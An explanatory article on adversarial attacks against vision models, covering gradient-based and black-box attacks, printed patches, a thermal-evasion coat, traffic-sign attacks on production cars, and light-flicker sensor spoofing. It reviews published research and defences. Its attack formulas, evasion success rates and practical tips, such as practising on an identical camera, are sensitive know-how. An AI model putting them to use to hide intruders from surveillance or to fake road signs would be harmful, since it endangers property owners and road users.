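No other set of changes within the limit lowers the score further. (A pixel that is already fully black or white can move in only one direction, which weakens the attack slightly.)

For example, a colour image of 448 × 256 pixels contains 344,064 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If the values run from 0 to 1, every weight has a size of 0.001, and *ε* is 0.01 (about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image), the score falls by 344,064 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 3.44.

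| Image | Score | Confidence in a person |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Every value moved up or down by 0.01 at random | 1.99 to 2.01 | 0.88 |
| Every value moved by 0.01 against the sign of its weight | −1.44 | 0.19 |

Random noise barely changes the score because about half of the changes raise it and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The remaining effect grows only with the square root of the number of values, and here it is typically 0.01 × 0.001 × √344,064, or about 0.006. The attacker's changes shift the score nearly 600 times as much, although they change no pixel by more than the noise does. A manufacturer that tests a detector with grainy or badly lit pictures therefore learns very little about how well it will withstand a deliberate attack.

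In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tried this on a real weighted-sum model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They had to use a much larger *ε* of 0.25, partly because the images had only 784 pixels. People can still read the altered digits easily because the originals are almost pure black and white.

However, more pixels don't necessarily make the attack stronger. The ordinary score is a sum over the same pixels, so training may give smaller weights to a model with more inputs.

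### Correct code and a wrong answer

In the camera flaws described earlier, hand-written code accepted input, such as a Wi-Fi name containing a command, that broke a simple rule. The altered image breaks no such rule. It has the right dimensions, and every value lies between 0 and 1. The inference runtime loads the correct weights and multiplies them correctly. A runtime written from scratch by a second team would produce the same wrong answer.

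The fault is a mismatch between what the weights compute and what the owner means by "a person". Nobody wrote that meaning down, so a code reviewer has nothing to compare the weights with. Memory-safe programming languages don't prevent this, because the program never accesses memory it shouldn't.

This weakness is also harder to fix than a coding error. TP-Link could block every overlong ONVIF prefix with one length check. An equivalent check for images would have to reject any picture in which the model misses a person, so it would have to do the model's own job of detecting people. The developers can retrain the model on the picture used in the attack, but the attacker can then repeat the calculation with the new weights. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, has therefore issued a notice about trained models in general, not about one product.

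### From a weighted sum to a deep network

A deep network has many layers, with steps between them that are not simple sums, so no fixed list of weights connects each pixel to the final score. But for any particular image, a computer can calculate how much the error would change if each pixel value changed slightly. These sensitivities form the gradient, which takes the place of *w*.

Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to increase the error *L*:

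*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

Here *y* is the correct label and ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient with respect to the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient calculation. They used it with an *ε* of 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, to make GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, mislabel a photograph. A smaller network mislabelled 89.4% of the digit images altered by this method, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

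A stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps. After each step, the attacker recalculates the gradient and brings any pixel value that has moved more than *ε* from the original back within that limit. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard network that correctly classified 94.78% of ordinary test images. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, its accuracy fell to 0%.

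The attacker can also aim for a particular wrong label by reducing the error for that label. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) found that this needs only modestly larger changes than causing just any mistake, and that the difference shrinks as image resolution grows.

Other kinds of machine learning model can be fooled in the same way. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) used gradients to attack several widely used kinds of classifier, including support vector machines, an older method of sorting examples into categories.

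### Attacks without the weights

An attack that calculates a gradient directly is a white-box attack because it requires the model's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the model's outputs or work with a different model. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) distinguishes black-box attackers who can read a model's scores from those who see only its final decision.

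An attacker who can see the model's scores can estimate the gradient by experiment. They change part of the image slightly, submit it, and note whether the score for "person" goes up or down. Raising and lowering each of the 344,064 values separately would take 688,128 submissions, so practical methods change many values at once in random patterns and keep the combinations that help the attack.

When an attacker sees only the model's decision, such as whether an alert arrived, most small changes to a picture have no visible effect. The attacker can instead start with a heavily altered picture that the model already gets wrong and gradually move it back towards the original, checking that the answer stays wrong. This brings the picture close to the boundary between the two answers, where a single decision shows which side it is on.

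Making thousands of attempts in front of someone's home camera would be slow and conspicuous, so an attacker would do better to practise on another camera of the same model. With detailed logs like those HiddenLayer's researchers used, the attacker could run the faster kind of query attack.

### Transfer from one model to another

An attacker may not need to query the target device. They can train a substitute model for the same task, use its weights to calculate adversarial examples, and show them to the device. The attack succeeds if the examples transfer, meaning that they also fool a model they were not designed for. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research on such attacks, also recommends using a substitute to attack models such as decision trees, which have no gradient to follow.

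An attack designed to fool one model can also be very effective against similar models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks that differed only in their random starting conditions and combined their answers. The combined networks had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack was designed against all twelve, and 87.9% when it was designed against just one. A camera maker would gain little protection by running several similar detectors side by side.

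The same researchers found that different kinds of model often give the same wrong answer. They calculated attacks on a deep network and tested them on a simple weighted-sum classifier. When both models were wrong, the simple classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A third model, which gives confident answers only near patterns it has stored, agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time.

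These research models were trained on the same small set of digits, so attacks transfer between them more easily than they would between two manufacturers' cameras. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that the success rate of transferred attacks between small artificial models rose from 5% to 98% as the models' internal arrangements became more alike.

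### Surviving the printer, the distance and the angle

Someone standing in front of a camera can change only the appearance of what they carry or wear, so they cannot adjust every pixel by 0.01. They can, however, change the pixels showing those objects by much more. In the weighted sum, a large change to a few values can have the same effect as a small change to all of them. With the equal weights of the earlier example, changing 5% of the values by 0.2 also lowers the score by 3.44.

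A printed pattern must also work despite colour shifts from the printer and an unknown camera distance and angle. Each of these changes the pixels the model receives, so an attack designed for one exact view often fails after a slight turn.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by optimising the average result over many simulated views, a method they called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the altered pattern *x*′ that maximises

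E[log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x*′))] − *λ* · E[*d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*))]

The symbol *t* stands for one random view, which might rotate, shrink and darken the pattern and add camera noise. E is the average over all such views. *P*(*y* | *t*(*x*′)) is the probability that the model gives the pattern the attacker's chosen label *y* in that view. The logarithm heavily penalises views in which this probability is close to zero, so the attacker cannot get a good result by fitting a few views perfectly and ignoring the rest. The term with *d* measures how different the altered pattern looks from the original *x*, and *λ* sets how much weight that difference gets. An attacker who doesn't mind the pattern looking strange can leave this term out.

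At each step, the computer picks new random views and runs them through the model. It then works backwards through the model and the simulated camera to find which colours in the pattern to change. For a three-dimensional object, Athalye and colleagues simulated drawing the object in different positions. This is fairly simple because, once the position and lighting are fixed, each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface.

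The first test of the method used 1,000 flat images, each with a random target label. Across 1,000 new simulated views per image, the model gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the figure was 83.4%.

Researchers 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle by an image-recognition model, and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each.

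| Printed object | Attacker's chosen label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | 59 | 31 | 10 |

The model correctly labelled every photograph of unaltered prints, so ordinary printing errors do not explain the result. The simulation did not reproduce the real camera exactly, but it was close enough for the attack to work on the real camera too.

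The attacker has to change the pattern more to cover a wider range of views. A high average can also hide important failures, since a pattern that fails in only two views out of 100 may still trigger an alert on some cameras. To hide from a detector, the attacker minimises the average score for "person" instead of maximising the score for a chosen label. Researchers have since tried this in the field with printed patterns and clothing.

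### Why training produces such models: near-linearity

Salvatore and colleagues report that researchers still don't agree on why training so reliably produces models with this weakness, although the arithmetic explains how an attack works once a model exists. Their disagreement matters to anyone who builds cameras because each explanation implies a different remedy.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), one of the first papers to demonstrate adversarial examples, suggested that they might be extremely rare but spread so that one lies close to almost every image, much as there is a fraction close to every point on a number line. On this view, adversarial examples resulted from the complicated shape of a deep network.

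Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers build networks mainly from parts that behave almost like weighted sums, because these are easier to train, and that the networks therefore have the same weakness as weighted sums. If this is right, simple linear models should also be vulnerable, one step along the gradient should be enough for an attack, and wrong answers should fill broad regions instead of isolated points. An attack on one model should also work on others trained for the same task, because they learn similar weights. The group's experiments supported all of these predictions. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear account as generally accepted but argued against it.

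Later evidence has weakened the linear explanation of adversarial examples. A typical image classifier behaves like one linear function in one region of possible images and like another in the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from an ordinary image to its adversarial version and found that it crossed many such regions, and tended to cross more of them than lines in random directions. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks with many small steps work better than attacks with one large step. If the network were truly linear around each image, the small steps would have no advantage. These findings undermine the full explanation more than the gradient-based attack, because the gradient can still be a good guide when a network is only roughly linear.

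### Real but fragile patterns in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the weakness to the training data. Photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to tell a dog from a cat. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that improves its accuracy, so the model learns these patterns along with ears and tails. An attacker can fool the model by reversing a faint pattern without visibly changing the animal.

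They defined these terms for a task with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* is a number computed from the image *x*. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust.

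If this account is correct, a model should be able to learn something true about ordinary pictures from adversarial changes alone. To test this, the researchers took a set of small photographs in ten categories and altered each one slightly so that a standard model gave it a randomly chosen label, then replaced the correct label with the random one. To a person, the labels in the new set looked meaningless. Yet a new model trained on that set correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

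In a harder version, they gave every picture in a category the same wrong label. Every dog, for example, was labeled as a cat, so the visible animal consistently matched the wrong answer. The new model still got 43.7% of ordinary test pictures right, which is hard to explain unless the small changes contain real information about the categories.

The account also explains transfer, since separate models trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same faint patterns. When the researchers trained five network designs on their relabelled pictures, the designs that learned most from the pictures were also fooled most often by transferred attacks. Even *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), a later critique, credits the account with explaining why adversarial examples exist and why they transfer.

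This account does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples, constructed by another researcher, that use no such features and do not transfer to other models. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) also finds them in image networks with random weights, which have not been trained on any data. Where the account does apply, some of the detector's accuracy comes from patterns an attacker can reverse, so removing them may make the camera miss more people in ordinary use. Adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training set, involves this trade-off.

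### The geometry of many dimensions

A third group of explanations is based on the large number of values in an image. An image with *n* values corresponds to a point in a space with *n* dimensions. When *n* is large, almost all points in a large region lie very close to its edge, so a small change may be enough to give almost any image a different label.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) used an artificial task in which a model had to identify which of two spheres, one inside the other, a point came from. Some models made fewer than one mistake in ten million random points, yet most points were still close to a misclassified one. The paper proves that when any model gets a small fixed share of the points wrong, the typical distance to a mistake shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of dimensions, so quadrupling the dimensions halves the distance.

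Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result for any classifier, even a perfect one. Suppose the images lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and the classifier gives a certain label to no more than half of it. Of the images that truly belong to that label, the share that is correctly classified and more than *ε* away from a different answer is at most

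*V* · √(π/8) · e^(−(*n*−1)*ε*²/2)

*V* measures how tightly the images cluster, and it is 1 if they are spread evenly over the sphere. For 344,064 values, an *ε* of 0.01 and evenly spread images, the formula gives about two safe images in 100 million.

Real photographs, however, are far from evenly spread. Pictures of people occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel patterns, most of which look like static. In this example the guarantee disappears once *V* reaches about 50 million, and clustering can easily exceed that in so many dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) measured the effect on real datasets and found that it could not be the only reason existing models are weak, so better ones may be possible.

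In the most direct test so far, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same high-resolution images to several sizes, so that the number of values changed but the subjects did not. As resolution increased, the images in each category clustered more tightly, contrary to what the theorems assume, yet attacks became easier. The researchers could not say whether the geometry of real images or the design of the networks was the cause. Manufacturers should not expect a higher-resolution input to make a detector harder to fool.

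Other geometric accounts focus on the space around real images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, describe real images as a thin sheet in a much larger space. Training teaches a model to separate points on the sheet but little about points just off it, and an image can move off the sheet in a great many directions. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) similarly proposes that the boundary between labels runs close along the sheet, with shallow dimples around the training images. A study cited by Salvatore and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the sheet, so moving off it cannot explain all of them.

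Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of all images that a network confidently gives one label. In their dataset of small images, real photographs of a category varied in only about 10 to 20 independent ways. The images that a standard network confidently assigned to that category varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible ways, and most looked like static to a person. If this set fills nearly the whole space of possible images, every image must lie close to it. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had sets that varied in fewer ways, as the researchers had predicted, but even the most resistant network's set varied in about 250.

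The way the researchers measured the sets may partly produce the correlation. They found the images in each set by starting from random noise and changing it until the network became confident. An easily fooled network requires only very small changes, so the final images still vary in almost as many ways as the noise did. The correlation is real, but it does not show that the size of the set causes the weakness.

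### Too many features in too little space

The newest explanation is based on superposition, in which a layer with 500 internal numbers can represent far more than 500 features by overlapping them. When one feature becomes active, those that overlap with it appear slightly active too. This does little harm in ordinary pictures, where few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many features so that the small overlaps add up in one direction, just as the pixel changes do in the weighted sum.

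Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested small models that had to represent 100 features with 20 internal numbers, so the features overlapped. More overlap made the models easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the overlap. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps in similar models to predict the best attack. Their predictions closely matched the attacks that a gradient-based search later found.

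This account and the one about fragile patterns can both be true. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that a model trained to resist attacks drops its fragile features and so has fewer to fit into the same space. In an artificial dataset where the researchers chose which features were fragile, the model dropped exactly those. In a full-size image network, Gorton and Lewis could show only that resistance to attack correlates with signs of less overlap between features, because nobody yet has a way to reduce the overlap directly and see whether the attacks stop working.

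## Printed patterns and clothing that hide people and signs from cameras

An adversarial patch is a printed or worn pattern that makes a model misread the scene containing it. HiddenLayer's researchers chose their car and dog pictures by trial and error, but most patches are computed over many simulated views, as the turtle's pattern was. Researchers have put such patterns on paper, T-shirts, coats and road signs. Some hide people well in experiments, but most of the published sign attacks that researchers tried on ordinary cars failed.

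### The objection that cameras move

A car approaching a stop sign photographs it many times, from different distances and angles. In 2017, Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth argued that adversarial patterns on signs are therefore largely harmless, because a pattern that fools the detector in one picture will probably fail in the next. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) write in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that Lu's group showed such patterns lost much of their effect when they were printed and when the light, distance or angle changed.

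Three of the four soon weakened their own case. According to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), they hid a real sign from a detector before the end of the year but did not show that the same pattern worked on other models. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues made stickers for stop signs that also fooled a second model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported printed signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving, and claimed that this was the first successful physical attack of its kind on a commercial system.

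These experiments disproved the claim that no pattern can keep working as the camera moves. But to hide a sign or a person, a pattern has to work from nearly every position the camera passes through, and many published patterns don't.

### From a sheet of paper to a T-shirt

In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé made the best-known early attack on person detectors. They printed a pattern on a sheet of paper, and the detector missed the person holding it. Their target was YOLOv2, an early member of a widely used family of fast object detectors.

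A sheet of paper has to face the camera, so other researchers moved the pattern onto clothing. Cloth wrinkles and stretches, which distorts the pattern. Xu and colleagues (2020) simulated this distortion when designing an adversarial T-shirt. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shirt worked only from the front. Such flat patterns usually fail once the wearer turns more than about 50 degrees away from the camera. Later designs covered more of the body to work from several sides, or imitated ordinary prints so that people would not notice them.

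Patterns also lose fine detail as the wearer moves away, because each camera pixel covers a larger piece of the pattern and averages the colours in it. Bagley and colleagues tried to prevent this by building their patches from larger blocks of uniform colour. In a digital test, they pasted the patches onto photographs of people and measured the average precision of the detector YOLOv2, a score that falls when the detector misses people or makes false detections. With the score for unaltered photographs set at 100, a random pattern lowered it to 92, the patch by Thys and colleagues to 25, and the best patch by Bagley and colleagues to 16.

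They then tested the patches with a real camera. They showed each patch on a screen, next to life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, so that they could change the patch without moving anything else. The camera stood 2 to 9 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down. The new patches usually lowered the detector's scores more than the 2019 patch did, but the effect of all the patches tended to shrink with distance and varied unpredictably between camera positions.

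Bagley and colleagues reported average scores, not how often a person would have escaped detection. When real people wore or held the patches in difficult positions, the patches usually failed if the person moved or turned them. The researchers also tried the patches on other detectors in the physical world, but judged the results "not good enough to be reported". An attacker who doesn't know which detector a camera uses would face this problem.

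Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tried to design a patch that is harder for a detector to resist. Most patches only lower the score for "person", while theirs also shifts the predicted box away from the person and disrupts the step that removes duplicate boxes for the same object. They printed it as a square 24 centimetres across and ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances and three angles. They report high success rates, but the camera was only 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres away, and the wearer either faced it or turned 30 degrees to one side. Someone at a front door might stand that close to a doorbell camera, but a camera on a wall or a pole normally films people from much further away.

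Results from different laboratories are also hard to compare. Yan and colleagues tested the 2019 patch method digitally on the same detector and photographs as Bagley and colleagues, but measured an average precision of 5.7, while Bagley's group had measured 25. The two groups may have used different patch sizes or training settings, either of which could change the result. A new patch that beats an old one in its inventors' own test may therefore not be much of an advance.

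### A coat that hides its wearer from a thermal camera

Thermal cameras record heat instead of visible light, so ordinary printed colours do little against them. Researchers first tried small light bulbs on a board, and later tried heated clothing and insulating materials. One early insulated garment looked strange in ordinary light and took seven people more than two weeks to make.

The coat that Zhu and colleagues designed looks ordinary because the insulation is on the inside. Its 36 small squares of insulating material block body heat, so they appear dark in a thermal picture. The researchers trained the YOLOv9 detector further on thermal street scenes. They then simulated how a person wearing the coat would look from every direction and moved the squares to lower the detector's score as far as possible.

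Volunteers then turned on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 metres from a thermal camera. The researchers took 6,000 images from 100 videos and counted how often the detector missed the person.

| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 7% | 8% |
| Coat with squares in random positions | 27% | 23% |
| Coat with squares in calculated positions | 80% | 77% |

The coat with randomly placed squares contained the same amount of insulation, so the arrangement of the squares explains most of the effect and blocking heat explains only a small part. More insulation did not help either, as 60 squares worked slightly less well than 36 in simulation.

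The calculated pattern worked from all sides at 5 metres, unlike the 2020 T-shirts. From the front, it hid the wearer in more than 78% of images between 3 and 8 metres, but its success rate fell quickly beyond 8 metres. Crossing the arms covered part of the pattern and reduced its success rate from 81% to 61%. The pattern also fades in hot weather because the insulation is then nearly as warm as the body.

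The success rate also depends on the confidence threshold. Zhu and colleagues counted a person as hidden if no matching detection scored above 0.7, a common setting in this research, and found that the attack was less successful at lower thresholds. The Wyze camera alerted its owner at 0.50, so a detector with that setting would probably detect the wearer more often.

Changing the detector had a larger effect. The coat made for YOLOv9 hid its wearer in 50% of images from YOLOv8, a close relative, but in only 19% from DINO, which has a different design. Another coat, with a pattern optimised against three detectors at once, raised these figures to 68% and 57%. Each test detector has a relative among those three, though, so a camera running a model unrelated to any of them might detect the wearer more often.

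### Cameras that combine visible light and heat

Zhu and colleagues made their coat look normal in visible light, so an ordinary camera next to the thermal one would probably still detect the wearer. To evade both cameras, an attacker needs a garment with the right colours and heat pattern in the same places.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, a survey by Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), describes a patch from 2023 that attacked both kinds of camera in the physical world, and one from 2025 designed to work across more detectors and scenes. Clothing from 2026 has a pattern that the wearer can activate with heat, so someone could walk past a guard in what looks like normal clothing and switch the pattern on later.

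The survey shows that such attacks are possible but not whether they work as often as the thermal coat, because it gives no success rates for them. It does note that fooling only one camera can expose the attacker, because the system can check for cases where one camera detects a person and the other doesn't.

### From a missed frame to a missed intruder

Most of these studies count the frames in which an attack succeeds, but a security system rarely acts on a single frame. Tracking software links the boxes from successive frames into a path and gives each path an identity. If the detector misses someone briefly, the tracker can continue the path until the detector finds the person again. Dela Cruz and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should test the whole system over time, because an attack that succeeds in one frame may have little practical effect.

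Zhu and colleagues took three images per second from their videos of the thermal coat. At that rate, a ten-second walk produces 30 images, and a detector that misses the wearer in 80% of them still detects the wearer in about six. If the misses were independent, the chance of escaping detection in all 30 would be 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800. Misses probably cluster at certain angles and distances, which would make the chance higher.

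The outcome also depends on the alert rule. A system that alerts on one confident detection would catch this wearer, while one that needs detections in most of the recent frames might not. Frigate's median rule is closer to the second kind, so a pattern that lowers the score in most frames could keep the few high-scoring detections from triggering an alert. Checking several frames is not a protection in itself, and a manufacturer has to measure how its own rule responds.

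Attacks can also target trackers. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe a printed patch from 2024 that disrupts how a tracker tells people apart. Such an attack can make the system swap two people's identities and follow the wrong person, even though it detects both. Other attacks make the system detect people who aren't there. Many false detections could distract the staff who have to check each alert, which may help an intruder more than briefly disappearing would.

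A guard watching the video will easily notice someone carrying a large, brightly coloured pattern, even if the detector misses them. But a guard with dozens of screens may look only when an alert arrives, so an attack that prevents the alert can also keep the guard from looking. Covering the same path with several cameras helps, because the intruder has to fool each one from a different angle.

Dela Cruz and colleagues arrange the tests into five stages: digital images, short-range laboratory tests, changes of distance and camera, tracking over time, and combined visible and thermal cameras. They find that most studies stop at the early stages. The tests by Yan's group reach the second stage. Tests of Zhu's coat reach the third, with good results up to 8 metres. Nobody has reported what happens when someone wearing the coat walks through a working surveillance system.

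### Published attacks against production cars

Tests with road signs provide better evidence about finished products, because researchers can borrow or rent a car and check whether its dashboard shows the right sign. Wang and colleagues did this with four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal exactly which cars they tested, but all are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

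Wang and colleagues selected three published attacks that hide signs: the 2018 stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, a 2019 design by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 design by Jia and colleagues that had already fooled one unnamed car. None of the three groups had released its code, so Wang's group rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. Wang's group did not know which models the cars used, so it calculated each pattern on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and the slower Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patterns also fooling the cars' models.

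The researchers put up stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on the empty roof of a car park and drove towards them at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. They tested each of the 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign three times.

The researchers also tested the cars' memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there.

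| Car | Sign | Remembers a hidden sign | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The two successful attacks worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models.

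A high transfer rate in the laboratory did not predict success on the road. The 2022 design fooled none of the four cars, although it had the highest original transfer rate, 89.8%. The 2018 stickers had originally transferred in only 18.9% of cases, but the version calculated on Faster R-CNN reliably hid the stop sign from Car 2, as did the 2019 design calculated on YOLOv5.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four. Still, the tests show that buyers cannot assume every car is safe. Car 2 never showed the stop sign when either of two patterns was used, and anyone with enough skill could have rebuilt both patterns from published papers.

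### Why remembering a sign defeats many hiding attacks

If a car stores the signs it detects, a single detection keeps a stop sign on the display until the car has passed it, even if the detector misses the sign in every later frame. A pattern can therefore hide the sign only if it works at every moment when the car could store it.

Wang and colleagues put this into a formula. Suppose the approach contains *m* separate moments, each long enough for the car to store a detection, and the attack succeeds in each with probability *x*. Then

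chance of hiding a real sign = *x*ᵐ

chance of creating a fake sign = 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, an attack meant to hide a real sign succeeds in about 3% of approaches, while one meant to create a fake sign succeeds in about 97%. Both would score 50% on a conventional test.

The researchers applied a fuller version of the formula to the three hiding attacks. This time they gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and measured how often each pattern hid a stop sign at distances up to 30 metres. They then estimated how often a car with memory travelling at 25 to 35 mph would miss the sign altogether.

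| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues (2018) | 57% | 7% |
| Zhao and colleagues (2019) | 87% | 45% |
| Jia and colleagues (2022) | 48% | 5% |

The 2018 stickers hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The car would still show the driver the sign, though perhaps late. This is a stronger form of the earlier objection by Lu and colleagues, because the pattern now has to work throughout the approach, not just for most of it.

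The formula probably makes hiding look somewhat harder than it is. It multiplies the chances of success at each moment as if they were independent, but a pattern that works at 12 metres is likely to work at 11 metres too. The car-park test may also have made hiding look harder. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, while at 30 mph it takes less than four, so the slow approach gave the cars many more chances to detect the sign.

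Sign memory also does not explain which cars resisted the attacks. Car 1 had no such memory but withstood all six attacks, while Car 2 had it and was the only car that any attack fooled. The attacks probably also failed because the patterns did not transfer to the unknown models running in the cars. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor, but they could not look inside the systems to find the others.

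### Fake signs that the car remembers

The same memory helps an attacker who creates a false sign. The attacker has to fool the car only once during the approach, and the car then remembers the sign until it has passed the spot. The 2019 design by Zhao and colleagues has one version that hides a stop sign and another that creates one. Wang and colleagues estimated success rates on unfamiliar models of 12% for the hiding version and 64% for the creating version. The hiding version had appeared stronger when success was counted frame by frame.

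Later tests on cars fit this prediction. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an AI image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a detector classifies as a particular road sign. They report a 97% success rate for two types of sign on production cars from two leading brands, and an average of 83% in physical tests across different distances, angles and lighting.

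An earlier method that used an image generator did much worse in Ma and colleagues' tests. It succeeded only 15% of the time, and 68% of the people they asked recognised its pictures as real traffic signs, often because the word "STOP" or a number was still legible. Ma and colleagues steered the generator away from such features. They also let the attacker supply a reference picture, which helped with signs that were rare in the generator's training data, such as Chinese speed limit signs.

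An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt, without touching a real sign. The researchers warn that a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could make an automated car brake suddenly and cause a rear-end collision. When they tested a complete driving system using a research platform, their pictures caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while the earlier attacks never did.

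The danger on the road depends on how a car uses the sign. A driver can ignore an absurd speed limit shown on the dashboard, but if the car adjusts its own speed, the false sign can trigger the brakes directly. The 97% figure is for recognition of the sign, not the share of cars that would stop.

### Use outside the laboratory

It is unclear whether anyone has used an adversarial pattern to commit a crime. The experiments described here used volunteers, cardboard figures or cars that the researchers controlled, and Wang and colleagues reported their results to the manufacturers of all four cars. The survey by Dela Cruz and colleagues covers the field from 2017 to 2026 and mentions no criminal case, but it is deliberately limited to technical questions, so the omission is weak evidence that no case exists.

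Such a crime would also be hard to count. GreyNoise's decoys record attacks on Hikvision's code, but no comparable network records attempts to evade cameras with patterned clothing. If a camera missed a burglar wearing such clothing, the owner could easily conclude that the camera had malfunctioned.

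## Light, sound and radio signals aimed at the sensor

In sensor spoofing, an attacker uses light, sound or radio waves to make a sensor record something false. This differs from wearing a printed pattern, which changes the scene that the camera then records accurately. A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as brightness or air pressure, into a voltage, measures the voltage at set times and passes on the results as numbers. If the attacker's signal gets into the voltage, the numbers are wrong before any software reads them. They still have the right format, so a length check or a login page won't stop them.

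Hand-written software has always been vulnerable to signals aimed at the sensor. A step counter with a simple counting rule will count steps that nobody took if sound shakes its motion sensor in the right rhythm. A trained model adds another danger, because a small disturbance with a carefully chosen shape may make it detect a particular object or spoken command that isn't there.

### Flickering light and cameras that read row by row

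Many camera chips have a rolling shutter, which means that they expose and read one row of pixels after another. If a light blinks while the chip works its way down the picture, some rows receive the light and others don't. The picture then shows alternating bright and dark bands, as *Visible Light Communication using Led-Based AR Markers for Robot Localization* (2026) explains. A camera that reads *n* rows in *T* seconds covers *n*/*T* rows per second, and a light that blinks *f* times a second stays on for 1/(2*f*) seconds at a time. The height of each bright band, in rows, is therefore

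*w* = (*n*/*T*) × 1/(2*f*)

If a camera reads 1,080 rows one after another in 20 milliseconds, a light that blinks 500 times a second leaves bands 54 rows high. An attacker can set the height of the bands by changing the blinking rate, and their colour by changing the light source. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers used such bands to erase objects and to fake traffic-light signals. These attacks require studying the particular camera beforehand.

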